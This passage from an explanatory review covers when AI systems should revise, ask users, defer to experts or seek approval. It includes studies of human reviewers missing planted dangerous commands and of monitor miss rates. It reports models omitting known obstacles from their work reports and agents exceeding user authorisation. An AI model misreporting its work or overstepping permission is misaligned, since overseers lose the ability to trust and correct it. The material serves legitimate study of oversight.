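In Zhang's test of Llama-3.1-70B on 3,270 BoolQ questions, revising every answer spoiled 159 and repaired 122, a ratio of 1.3. To produce a net gain, a trigger would therefore have to flag wrong answers at more than 1.3 times the rate it flags right ones. Suppose a weak trigger flags 60 percent of the wrong answers and 40 percent of the right ones, a ratio of 1.5. The system would then repair about 73 answers and spoil about 64, turning a loss of 37 answers into a gain of about 10, or only 0.3 percentage points.

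This calculation assumes that revision works equally well on flagged and unflagged answers. A signal that also predicted which errors revision would fix could do better. However, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a model's stated confidence didn't predict how good its corrections would be.

Zhang trained small classifiers that use the confidence and format of the first answer to decide when to revise it. The results ranged from clear success to complete failure.

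| Model and task | Keep first answer (% right) | Always revise | Revise when the classifier says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier let through useful revisions and blocked enough harmful ones to beat both simple policies. For Llama, nearly all of the gain came from revising, not from choosing when to revise. On Corr2Cause, which tests whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations, using the classifier meant missing a gain of 27.6 points. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records don't show that every classifier was tested on questions separate from those used to tune it. Even when Zhang chose among the three policies for each model and task, accuracy was lower than that of the first answers in 10 of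 the 82 cases.

Chen and colleagues found even less room for a trigger to help after they removed the format effects. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, often changed their answers, but their confidence was a poor guide to which ones needed changing. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters had better signals but hardly ever changed the content of an answer, so a trigger could improve little. Only one combination of model and task passed the test for a worthwhile trigger, and its gain on new questions was negligible. They also repeated a published method for revising only when confidence was low, using the original prompts on newer models, and didn't get the reported gain.

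## When should the system stop for a person, and what does the person add?

A model that tries again still has only its training and its prompt to work from. A person may know things that are in neither, such as what the user meant or which of two folders is safe to delete. But a person's time costs far more than a search or an extra sample, and the work usually stops until the person replies.

Systems pause for people in three ways. In a clarification, the system asks the user what a request means. An office assistant told to "book the usual room" might ask which of two rooms the user means. Only the user knows, and answering takes a few seconds. In an approval request, the system shows a person an action it has already chosen, such as deleting a folder, and waits for a yes or no. The person has to catch the rare action that shouldn't go ahead. In an expert handover, the system passes the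 whole case to someone such as a doctor or an engineer, who answers it or checks the model's answer. This takes the longest, and it helps only if the expert does better than the model on that case.

An uncertainty signal can detect an ambiguous request, because ambiguity often makes a model's sampled answers disagree. The signal may not flag a dangerous command, since a model that has misread an instruction can assign a high probability to the wrong action. Rules about which actions need a person's approval therefore usually depend on what an action could do, not on how unsure the model is.

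### Handing a case to an expert

Research on *learning to defer* studies how to divide cases between a model and a person. Let r be 1 if the system hands a case over and 0 if it keeps it. Let M be 1 if the model's answer would be wrong and 0 if it would be right, and let E be the same for the expert. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a review costs c, the system should choose r for each case to minimise the average of

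(1 − r)·M + r·(E + c)

Keeping a case has an expected cost equal to the model's chance of being wrong. Handing it over costs the expert's chance of being wrong, plus c. The system should therefore hand over a case when

P(expert is right) − P(model is right) > c

The left side is Lin and colleagues' intervention advantage, applied to an expert. If the expert is always right, the condition becomes Chow's rule from earlier, and the system can decide from the model's confidence alone. With a fallible expert, the best cases to hand over are those where the expert's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than the cost of the review, which may not be the cases where the model is least sure.

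Suppose an insurer uses a model to read claim forms. A wrong reading costs $200, and a specialist who earns $150 an hour needs six minutes to check a form. Each review costs $15, so c is 15/200, or 0.075. Form A is so badly scanned that hardly anyone can read it. Form B is clear but contains an abbreviation that the specialists know and the model often gets wrong.

| Form | Model right | Specialist right | Value of the improvement | Value minus cost of review |
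|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 60% | $10 | −$5 |
| B | 80% | 98% | $36 | +$21 |

A trigger based on the model's confidence would send form A to the specialist first, although only form B is worth the money. If the insurer had 100 forms of each kind and time for 100 reviews, 135 readings would be right with no reviews, 140 if the specialist reviewed the A forms, and 153 if the specialist reviewed the B forms.

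To apply the rule, a developer needs to know how often the expert is right on different kinds of cases. That requires past cases with both the expert's answer and the correct one, which are expensive to collect. The developer can then train a model to predict where the expert does better. If the expert is about equally reliable on every case, a threshold on the first model's confidence works just as well as this trained predictor. The same is true when a cheap model passes cases to a stronger one.

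The expert's accuracy also depends on how the system presents the case. People tend to agree with an answer they see before forming their own, an effect called anchoring. If seeing the model's reading first lowered the specialist's accuracy on form B from 98 to 86 percent, the improvement would be worth only $12 and each review would lose $3. A developer should measure the expert's accuracy in the working system, with the screen and workload the expert will actually have.

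### Asking when more than one option survives

A clarifying question is worth asking when a request has more than one reasonable reading. Conformal prediction, the family of methods behind the conformal risk control described earlier, gives the system a way to decide whether to ask. The system assigns a probability to each option and keeps every option above a calibrated cut-off. If more than one is left, it asks the user.

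*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) applies this method to a robot arm that moves cups and inserts blocks into holes. The robot's control program proposes ten movements. One model predicts the result of each movement, and another describes that result in words. The system merges movements with the same description into one option and adds a "none of the above" option. A language model that also handles images then estimates how likely each option is to be what the user wants.

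The paper illustrates this with three requests. The available movements would put the block in the back left hole, put it in the back right hole, or fail to insert it.

| Option | "Back left corner" | "My dominant-hand side" | "Front left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot fails to insert the block | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Block goes into the back left hole | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Block goes into the back right hole | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
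| None of the above | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.87 |

Suppose the cut-off is 0.30. For the first request, only the back left hole remains, so the robot goes ahead. For the second, both holes remain, so the system asks whether the user wants left or right. For the third, only "none of the above" remains, because none of the proposed movements would reach the front left hole. The instruction was already clear, so rephrasing it would not help. The system instead asks a person to take the controls and correct the movement, then uses the correction to train the robot.

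With a lower cut-off, the system asks more questions. At 0.06, the back right hole would also pass the cut-off for the first request, so the system would ask about an instruction that had only one sensible reading.

#### Where the cut-off comes from

Yuan's team set the cut-off with 80 practice runs for which they knew the right options. Half of the instructions were ambiguous, such as "move the cup to a bin", so more than one option could be right. In each run, the system had to choose two or three times. The researchers took the lowest probability that the model gave to any right option in any of these choices. The run's score is 1 minus this probability, so it is high if the model gave a very low probability to something the user might have wanted.

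They wanted the surviving options to include all the right ones at least 85 percent of the time. With 80 runs, the method ranks the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 69th (81 × 0.85, rounded up). The cut-off is 1 minus that score, so a 69th score of 0.70 would give the cut-off of 0.30 in the example above. Eleven of the 80 runs could then have a right option below the cut-off.

As with conformal risk control, the guarantee still holds when the model is poor, but the cut-off is lower, so the system asks more questions. In the experiments, language models were often overconfident when asked for the probabilities directly. When the model reasoned step by step first, it treated almost everything as ambiguous, and in some versions the robot asked a question nearly every time.

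Yuan's team got better results by splitting the estimate into parts. The model first lists what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is. It then estimates the probability of each option under each meaning, and the system averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each meaning is. For example, a user might ask for a block to go on the "dominant-hand side" when every proposed movement puts it in the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the model tends to choose the right-hand hole with high confidence. If it first puts the chance that the user is left-handed at 20 percent, most of that 20 percent goes to "none of the above".

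#### What the questions achieved

The researchers compared the system with Forewarn, an earlier method that also uses a model to choose among movements but never asks questions. The table shows the percentage of successful trials, with 20 trials in each cell.

| Task | Instruction | Forewarn | With questions | With questions, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin | Clear | 80 | 85 | 90 |
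| Cup into a bin | Ambiguous | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| Block into a hole | Clear | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Block into a hole | Ambiguous | 40 | 55 | 70 |
| Nut onto a peg (simulated) | Clear | 65 | 60 | 70 |
| Nut onto a peg (simulated) | Ambiguous | 25 | 55 | 65 |

With ambiguous instructions, the number of successes over the three tasks rose from 23 to 35 out of 60. A difference of 15 percentage points on a single task is only three trials, but successes increased on all three tasks. With clear instructions, questions made a difference of only one trial either way, as expected. The last column includes the benefit of physical corrections, so it measures more than the value of asking.

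The system also needed less physical help than two other methods. On the cup task, human input took up 6 percent of the steps. It took up 10 percent when a person watched the robot and stepped in at will, and 16 percent when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its control program disagreed. These figures count each question as one step, however long the user takes to answer, and leave out the time the person spent watching the robot.

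KnowNo, an earlier method of this kind, assumed that the robot could carry out any plan it chose. The "none of the above" option removes that assumption, but Yuan's team still assume that the predicted results and their descriptions are correct. If the description is "back left hole" but the block would miss it, the system can be confident about the wrong movement. The team had to recalibrate the cut-off after each round of retraining because the robot's movements had changed.

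### When a coding agent stops to ask

Many commercial agents have no calibrated cut-off for when to ask a person a question. The model decides when to stop, based on its training and instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies this behavior in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or the user interrupts it. Claude sorted the reasons for stopping into groups because researchers could not read the conversations under the company's privacy rules.

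| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords, tokens or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

The first and third reasons concern what the user wants, and together they account for nearly half of the stops. In another third, the agent asked for something it couldn't get by itself, such as a test result or a password, and resampling would not have supplied it. In only about one stop in nine did Claude choose to ask for approval, not counting the permission prompts that the software shows automatically.

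Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model can recognize its own uncertainty to some degree, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it starts, may also affect the figures. The difference could also arise because complex tasks have more steps, so even an agent that paused at random would pause more often on them. Testing whether the questions come at the right moments would require running the same tasks with and without the questions, as Vasudev and colleagues did for their critic.

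The previous section also gives reason for caution, since the models tested with Belief-Augmented Generation often classified a question as ambiguous when they actually lacked the knowledge to answer it.

Users' reasons for interrupting Claude give a rough idea of what it failed to ask about. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude might have prevented some of these interruptions by asking a question. Another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a clarifying question would have done little to prevent most of those.

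#### Obstacles the model leaves out

A person can't help with a problem that the agent never mentions. If an agent can't open a file, it might guess at the contents, finish the task and report success. According to an overview from OpenAI's system card, relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company's two new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that additional instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

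A system that relies on the model to ask for help should also watch for obstacles itself. When a file is missing or a command fails, the software running the agent receives an error message and could pause or add the error to the final report, even if the model doesn't mention it.

### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these prompts. When Claude presented a whole plan, they rejected it 39 percent of the time.

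The 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't paying attention. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which has little to do with safety. Measuring attention requires showing people commands they should refuse.

Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic also ran its automatic check, a model that reviews each action, on the same commands.

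The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), and the automatic check blocked 937 (89 percent). The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. Both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

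A system that required both the check and the tester to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone. The testers refused about 5 percent of the commands that the check had missed, but 15 percent of those it had caught. This is a poor result under the deferral rule, because the testers added least where a second opinion was most needed.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a likely explanation for the drop, though testers who reached 50 prompts may also have worked faster or less carefully from the start.

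#### Limits of the experiment

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete a month of work. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

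The 13.6 percent average is fairly precise, with a margin of error of about two points either way. But each tester saw just one planted command, so the results can't show whether a few careful people catch most dangerous commands or nearly everyone catches a few. The planted commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas a real mistake may look harmless unless the reviewer knows the project.

The article gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, has figures for a previous version of the check. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real actions that Claude Code took inside the company. It also missed 17 percent of a small sample of 52 cases in which Claude, doing real work, had gone beyond what the user had authorised.

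Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. This suggests that the experiment's result applies to real work. It is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because a model judged how serious the harm was.

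#### Fewer and better prompts

The earlier check works in two stages. A fast filter flags or passes each action that isn't on a list of safe ones. The second stage then reasons about the flagged actions and decides whether to block them. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of the 52 harmful ones. Adding the second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised the misses to 17 percent.

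Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. A person who reviews every command for five seconds spends almost 14 hours and, at the testers' average rate, catches one or two of the dangerous ones. An automatic check that catches 89 percent and has a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent flags about 49 commands, nine of them dangerous. If a person reviewed only those, nearly one in five would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand, and the person would have time to look at each one properly. These rates come from different tests of different versions, and nobody in the experiment reviewed such a shortlist, so the example only shows how much a filter can reduce the workload.

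When Claude Code blocks a command, the model gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. The system turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to another attempt without interrupting anyone.

The check receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations because they might lead the check to allow something harmful. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, if a user wrote "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) and the agent overwrote the project's shared history, the check might accept the vague request as permission.

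The user knows whether "clean up" was supposed to include overwriting the shared history. In such cases, a specific question such as "Do you want me to overwrite the shared history?" would probably help more than a prompt showing the command, because it asks what the user intended and doesn't require them to work out what a line of code would do.

Too many prompts can also lead people to switch them off. By June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, and says that replacing this review with the automated check is arguably a step backwards.

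### Does reviewing wear people out?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that poor review results largely from how companies design agents. They summarize their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". It is a position paper based on earlier research and contains no new experiment.

Part of the argument is that, during a single session, the user must judge whether each of the agent's actions is safe while also trying to finish a task. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Most requests are routine, so people get used to approving them quickly and find it hard to slow down and think carefully when an unusual one appears. This is usually called approval fatigue, and it fits the drop from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment.

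The other part concerns months or years of use. Mitchell and colleagues start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about industrial automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to take over in the rare cases that the machine can't handle. A programmer who no longer writes code might likewise lose the skill needed to find a mistake in an agent's code. They cite studies of fading skills and weaker critical thinking among people who use AI, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These studies don't show that reviewers of agents get worse over the years, and Anthropic's experiment covered only single sessions.

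Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies may treat people's approvals as a sign that an agent did well and train later versions on them. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training would favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which are easier to approve without thinking. The next version would be harder to review well. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened.

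#### Objections and replies

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that people using a search engine evaluate a result, while people using an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to form good habits.

Anthropic's February data suggest users adapt to some extent. New users let Claude Code run without their approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This could be a better use of their attention, but the data don't show how many serious errors users caught or missed.

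Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools can help by showing people what an agent did and why, but they point out that people also need attention and skill to read an explanation, and that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. They say experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. This is a reason not to rely too much on the fact that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans, because even a careful review can miss a harmful step that the plan leaves out.

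A third objection is that human review will become unnecessary as models are better aligned with what people want. The reply is that this hasn't happened yet, and that regulations require oversight now. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that training on people's preferences can't replace good review if the people giving them have stopped paying attention.

#### Possible remedies

The table gives some of the main remedies the paper lists for the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them.

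| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| People agree with an answer they have already seen | Have them record their own decision first |
| People approve important actions by habit | Ask what the approval depends on, or offer several options instead of yes or no |
| There are too many prompts | Let the agent handle routine actions within set limits, and show related changes together |
| Nobody knows whether reviewers are paying attention | Plant known errors and count how many they catch |
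| Reviewers get tired | Schedule breaks, rotate tasks and share long jobs among several people |
| Reviewers lose their skills | Have them regularly do the task without AI |
| Reviewers benefit from approving | Give the review to someone else, and drop targets that reward speed |

Some of these remedies add work to each decision, so an organisation can't apply them to every command. Recording a decision first may be sensible for a medical diagnosis, but not for the hundredth harmless file edit. The system has to prompt people less often before it can ask them to think more about each prompt. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8 percent of the actions sampled from customers' agents appeared to be irreversible, so asking only about those would produce about 8 prompts per 1,000 actions. But Claude made that classification too, and a reversible action can still be harmful, for example if nobody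 notices it in time.

Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge drawbacks to the remedies. Early evidence suggests that people like a system less when it makes them think harder before agreeing. Tracking how long each review takes is a form of surveillance, and managers could use the records to judge employees' performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed may simply wait longer before clicking.

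Planting errors is the most direct way to find out what a reviewer adds, and Anthropic's experiment was a large test of this kind. A single reviewer who catches 3 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 15 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 38 percent, so an organisation would have to pool results from several reviewers or collect them over several weeks. It could then use the measured rate in the deferral rule instead of assuming that the person is always right, and compare rates early and late in a shift to decide when reviewers need a break.

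## What changes when the model works through many steps?

An agent may need dozens of steps to book a trip or repair a program, and each step depends on the ones before it. Suppose an agent has a 98 percent chance of getting each step right when all earlier steps were right, and one wrong step ruins the task. It would complete 82 percent of ten-step tasks but only 36 percent of 50-step tasks.

Early mistakes also spread to later steps. If an agent misreads a search result and writes down the wrong flight date, the date stays in its text and the agent goes on treating it as fact. Some actions, such as paying for the ticket, can't be undone, so help is most useful before the agent takes them, as Lin and colleagues point out. A system that monitors an agent has to decide whether to intervene in a run, at which step, and with what kind of help.

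### Why confidence in each step doesn't add up

One way to estimate the chance that a whole task succeeds is to multiply the agent's confidence in each step. Lin's team show that this can fail even when the confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a task has two steps and each succeeds half the time, so the product is 25 percent. If both steps depend on whether the agent understood the request, they succeed or fail together, and the task succeeds 50 percent of the time. If each step succeeds only when the other fails, the task never succeeds. For success rates p₁ and p₂ with a correlation of ρ, the chance that both steps succeed is

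p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

In tests on ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, agents were more likely to succeed at a step if they had succeeded at earlier ones, so multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated the chance that all the steps would succeed. Overconfidence makes the estimate too high, and this effect was the stronger of the two in a test with short chains of questions. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

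*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) splits the uncertainty of each decision into a part from the decision itself and a part inherited from earlier decisions. The system samples several candidate actions at each step, carries out one, and measures how much the others differ from it. The more they differ, the more uncertainty later steps inherit. This raised AUROC by 2.3 to 11 points over methods that score each step separately and then combine the scores. But if all the candidates at an early step contain the same mistake, later steps inherit no uncertainty from it. UProp also doesn't choose a correction, since it only scores the run.

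### Trying every correction at every step

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured what corrections achieve by trying them at every step except the last. They recorded 1,864 runs by two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on tasks from the benchmarks ALFWorld, AppWorld and WebShop. In AppWorld, the agent writes code to operate simulated apps, and automatic tests check the result. In WebShop, it has to buy a product that matches a description.

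The researchers replayed each run up to a given step, inserted a message with one of four kinds of correction, and let the agent continue to the end.

| Correction | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Reflection | Its own assessment of its progress, and an instruction to reflect before every later action |
| Critic feedback | A critique by a model that has checked the work in a copy of the environment, with a corrected next action |
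| Stronger-model assistance | A next action chosen by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to carry out unchanged |
| Memory-based guidance | A diagnosis and suggested next actions, based on mistakes the agent made in other tasks |

This produced about 82,000 continuations, or 44 per run. The researchers recorded how much each one changed the final score, in what they call a stepwise outcome table. The table includes corrections that no trigger would have chosen. It also covers successful runs, which already have the full score, so they can only stay the same or get worse.

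#### Whether to intervene

Uncertainty was moderately good at predicting which runs would fail. On AppWorld, a classifier that combined 14 signals separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. A trigger based on this classifier would still interrupt many successful runs. When a correction was given at a random step of a successful run, every kind lowered the score on average, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this loss may come from running the agent again, since a second run can fail even without a correction.

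#### Where to intervene

The signals were much worse at finding the step where a correction would help. Li's team ranked the steps of each failed run by uncertainty and by how much a correction improved the score. With memory-based guidance, the best signal had a median correlation of 0.15 between the two rankings. Every signal had a negative correlation in at least a quarter of the runs.

That best signal was P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own output is right. It was one of the weakest signals for detecting failed runs with Gemma, and with Qwen its AUROC was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Yet it was the most consistent signal for finding the step to correct. For both agents and all four kinds of correction, the step it ranked first was more often the best one to correct than a random step was. A developer who chose signals by how well they predict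 failure would probably have rejected it.

Correcting the agent at a step judged wrong helped less than correcting it at one judged right. In runs that a correction could rescue, the first step judged wrong in hindsight was in the last third of the run, while the most helpful steps to correct were in the middle. This may be because the correction arrives after the step, when the agent has already acted on its mistake, whereas earlier advice might have prevented it.

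#### Which correction to use

The four kinds of correction overlapped somewhat in which runs they could rescue, with correlations of 0.17 to 0.66 between their best results. They overlapped very little in where it was best to intervene, with correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19 between their rankings of the steps. A trigger tuned for one kind of correction may therefore intervene at the wrong steps for another.

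### Handing an uncertain action to a stronger model

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) decides at every step whether a cheap model or an expensive one chooses the action. The cheap model first reasons about the situation and proposes an action. The system then computes the average negative log-probability of the action's tokens. If this average is above a threshold, the expensive model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

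The researchers used only the action's tokens because the reasoning before it gave a weaker signal. GPT-5.2 labelled 2,411 steps as right or wrong, and three measures based on token probabilities predicted those labels with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71 on the action and 0.60 to 0.68 on the reasoning. To set the threshold, the researchers ran the cheap model alone on 100 tasks and picked the value at which they would have called the expensive model about five times per task.

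The table shows the results on 400 ALFWorld tasks, with Qwen3-80B as the cheap model and GPT-5.2 as the expensive one.

| Set-up | Tasks completed (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3 | $9.22 |
| GPT-5.2 takes over at random steps | 77.0 | $14.15 |
| GPT-5.2 takes over when uncertainty is high | 80.8 | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3 | $45.21 |

Handing over about 15 percent of the steps to the expensive model matched its performance at roughly a third of the cost. But handing over random steps gave 8.7 points of the 12.5-point gain, so using the uncertainty signal to choose the steps added only 3.8 points, or 15 tasks out of 400. On MiniGrid, a maze with a locked door, the method raised success from 85.5 to 95.0 percent, compared with 93.0 percent for random handovers and 99.0 percent for GPT-5.2 alone.

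On ALFWorld, most handovers from the cheap model to the stronger one came late in a run. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the cheap model becomes less certain the further it goes down a failing path. The stronger model may therefore take over only after the important mistake, which is a serious weakness if the mistake can't be undone. Late steps also have longer prompts, so handing over at uncertain steps cost more than handing over at random ones.

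### Reflecting when confidence is low

A system can also ask the same model to think again. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) introduced one such method, AUQ, to stop a "spiral of hallucination", in which early errors spread through an agent's history. At each step, the agent writes an action, a confidence between 0 and 1, and an explanation of its doubts. The confidence and explanation stay in the history, so the agent can take the doubts into account in later steps.

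If the confidence is below a threshold, the system asks the model for three new proposals that address those doubts. It then adds up the confidence of proposals for the same action. Suppose two proposals are to open the drawer, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, and one is to check the shelf, with 0.95. The agent opens the drawer because that action has the higher total, 1.5. If the chosen action's average confidence is still low and the agent has been working with only its most recent steps, the system loads the full history and tries again.

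AUQ raised success from 63.6 to 74.3 percent on ALFWorld and from 29.3 to 42.9 percent on WebShop. Most of the gain came from the reflection, since keeping the doubts in the history without reflecting gave only 65.7 and 31.4 percent. Reflecting without a confidence trigger reached 66.4 and 33.4 percent, but that version also lacked the three proposals and the explanation of the doubts, so its lower scores can't be attributed to the missing trigger alone.

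The paper reports that AUQ corrected 14.3 percent of the original agent's failures and turned 3.6 percent of its successes into failures. On ALFWorld, those rates would have raised the success rate by only about 3 percentage points, but the actual gain was 10.7 points. The two figures differ by exactly that amount, which would match the gain if both were shares of all tasks. In that case, AUQ would have corrected about 39 percent of failures and lost about 6 percent of successes. At those rates, it would help any agent that fails more than about 13 percent of its tasks.

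Reflection also made the confidence scores less reliable. Confidence rose after reflection, often by more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, partly because successful runs started with high confidence. A system that checked confidence again after reflecting could therefore accept a bad plan. A confidence threshold of about 0.9 gave the best balance between success and the amount of work. Raising it to 0.95 made the agent recheck trivial steps, which added much more work but improved success only slightly.

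### When the same signal has opposite meanings

ReDAct and AUQ are both based on the assumption that a model needs more help when it is more uncertain. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with three small models on six kinds of task. The help was extra computation, such as trying out several candidate actions and keeping the best. For four of the tasks, the table shows the correlation between token entropy and how much the extra computation improved the outcome.

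| Task | Qwen3-4B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| APPS (writing code) | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| WebShop (shopping) | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |

On FEVER, high entropy was a reason to intervene with Llama but a reason not to intervene with the other two models. A threshold copied from one model to another could therefore select the steps where intervening does the most harm.

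The paper's explanation is that entropy can be high for two reasons. The agent may have several workable options, and trying them out will reveal the best. Or it may lack the information to judge any option, in which case further attempts build on the same bad basis. If a share q of the steps is of the second kind, the overall correlation is roughly

β − (α + β)·q

where β is the strength of the positive relationship in the first kind and α that of the negative relationship in the second. If α and β are equal, the correlation turns negative once more than half of the steps lack information. The share depends on what a model already knows, so changing the model can reverse the sign.

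An experiment on HotpotQA supports only part of this explanation, so the cause of the reversal is less well established than the reversal itself. When the researchers gave Qwen the evidence it needed, the correlation rose from −0.04 to +0.31, as predicted. When they withheld evidence, it also rose, to +0.12, although the formula predicts a fall.

#### How DIAL learns the direction

The paper's method, Direction-Informed Adaptive Learning (DIAL), learns from data whether each signal counts for or against intervening. During training, the system picks steps at random, so the choice doesn't depend on a signal whose meaning is still unknown. At each chosen step, it copies the environment, tries both the agent's usual action and one chosen with extra computation, and records which leads to a better result. It then fits a simple formula that uses entropy, the step number, the number of available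 actions and other features to predict whether intervening will help.

DIAL had the highest success rate of the seven methods compared in 16 of 18 combinations of task and model. Reversing the learned directions for Qwen on FEVER cut its success rate from 49.8 to 13.0 percent, below the 37.0 percent it reached with no intervention. But even with the learned directions, DIAL lowered Qwen's success rate on Plancraft, a crafting game, from 29.8 percent with no intervention to 23.3 percent.

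The success rates also depend on help that real systems seldom have. *From Uncertainty to Action* reports that DIAL uses its extra computation to rank candidate actions with the environment's own scoring function. In AppWorld, that would mean checking each action against the hidden tests that grade the task.

### Learning the value of each correction

The monitor in *From Uncertainty to Action*, called VoS (Value of Steering), predicts how much a correction at each step would change the final score, while DIAL predicts only whether an intervention would help. VoS's training data come from the outcome table, and its inputs are the step number and the 14 signals, including how each signal compares with its values elsewhere in the run. VoS always uses memory-based guidance. A version that could choose among the four kinds of correction did slightly better in one of six tests with Gemma and worse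 in the other five.

VoS can work during a run or after it. Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and the predicted gains at steps 3 to 6 are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.07. During the run, VoS intervenes at step 4, the first step with a gain above the threshold. After the run, it can compare all the steps, so it goes back to step 5, which has the largest gain, and lets the agent continue from there.

#### The harm budget

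The threshold comes from a harm budget, which limits the share of successful runs that the monitor disturbs. For each successful training run, the system finds the highest gain predicted at any step, using a model that hasn't seen that run. If there are 100 such runs and the budget is 10 percent, it sets the threshold so that only ten of them have a highest gain above it. If an agent would succeed on 70 of 100 new tasks, the monitor should then disturb about seven of those 70 runs. This keeps d in the formula for recovery and disruption at about 10 percent or less, even if every disturbed run fails.

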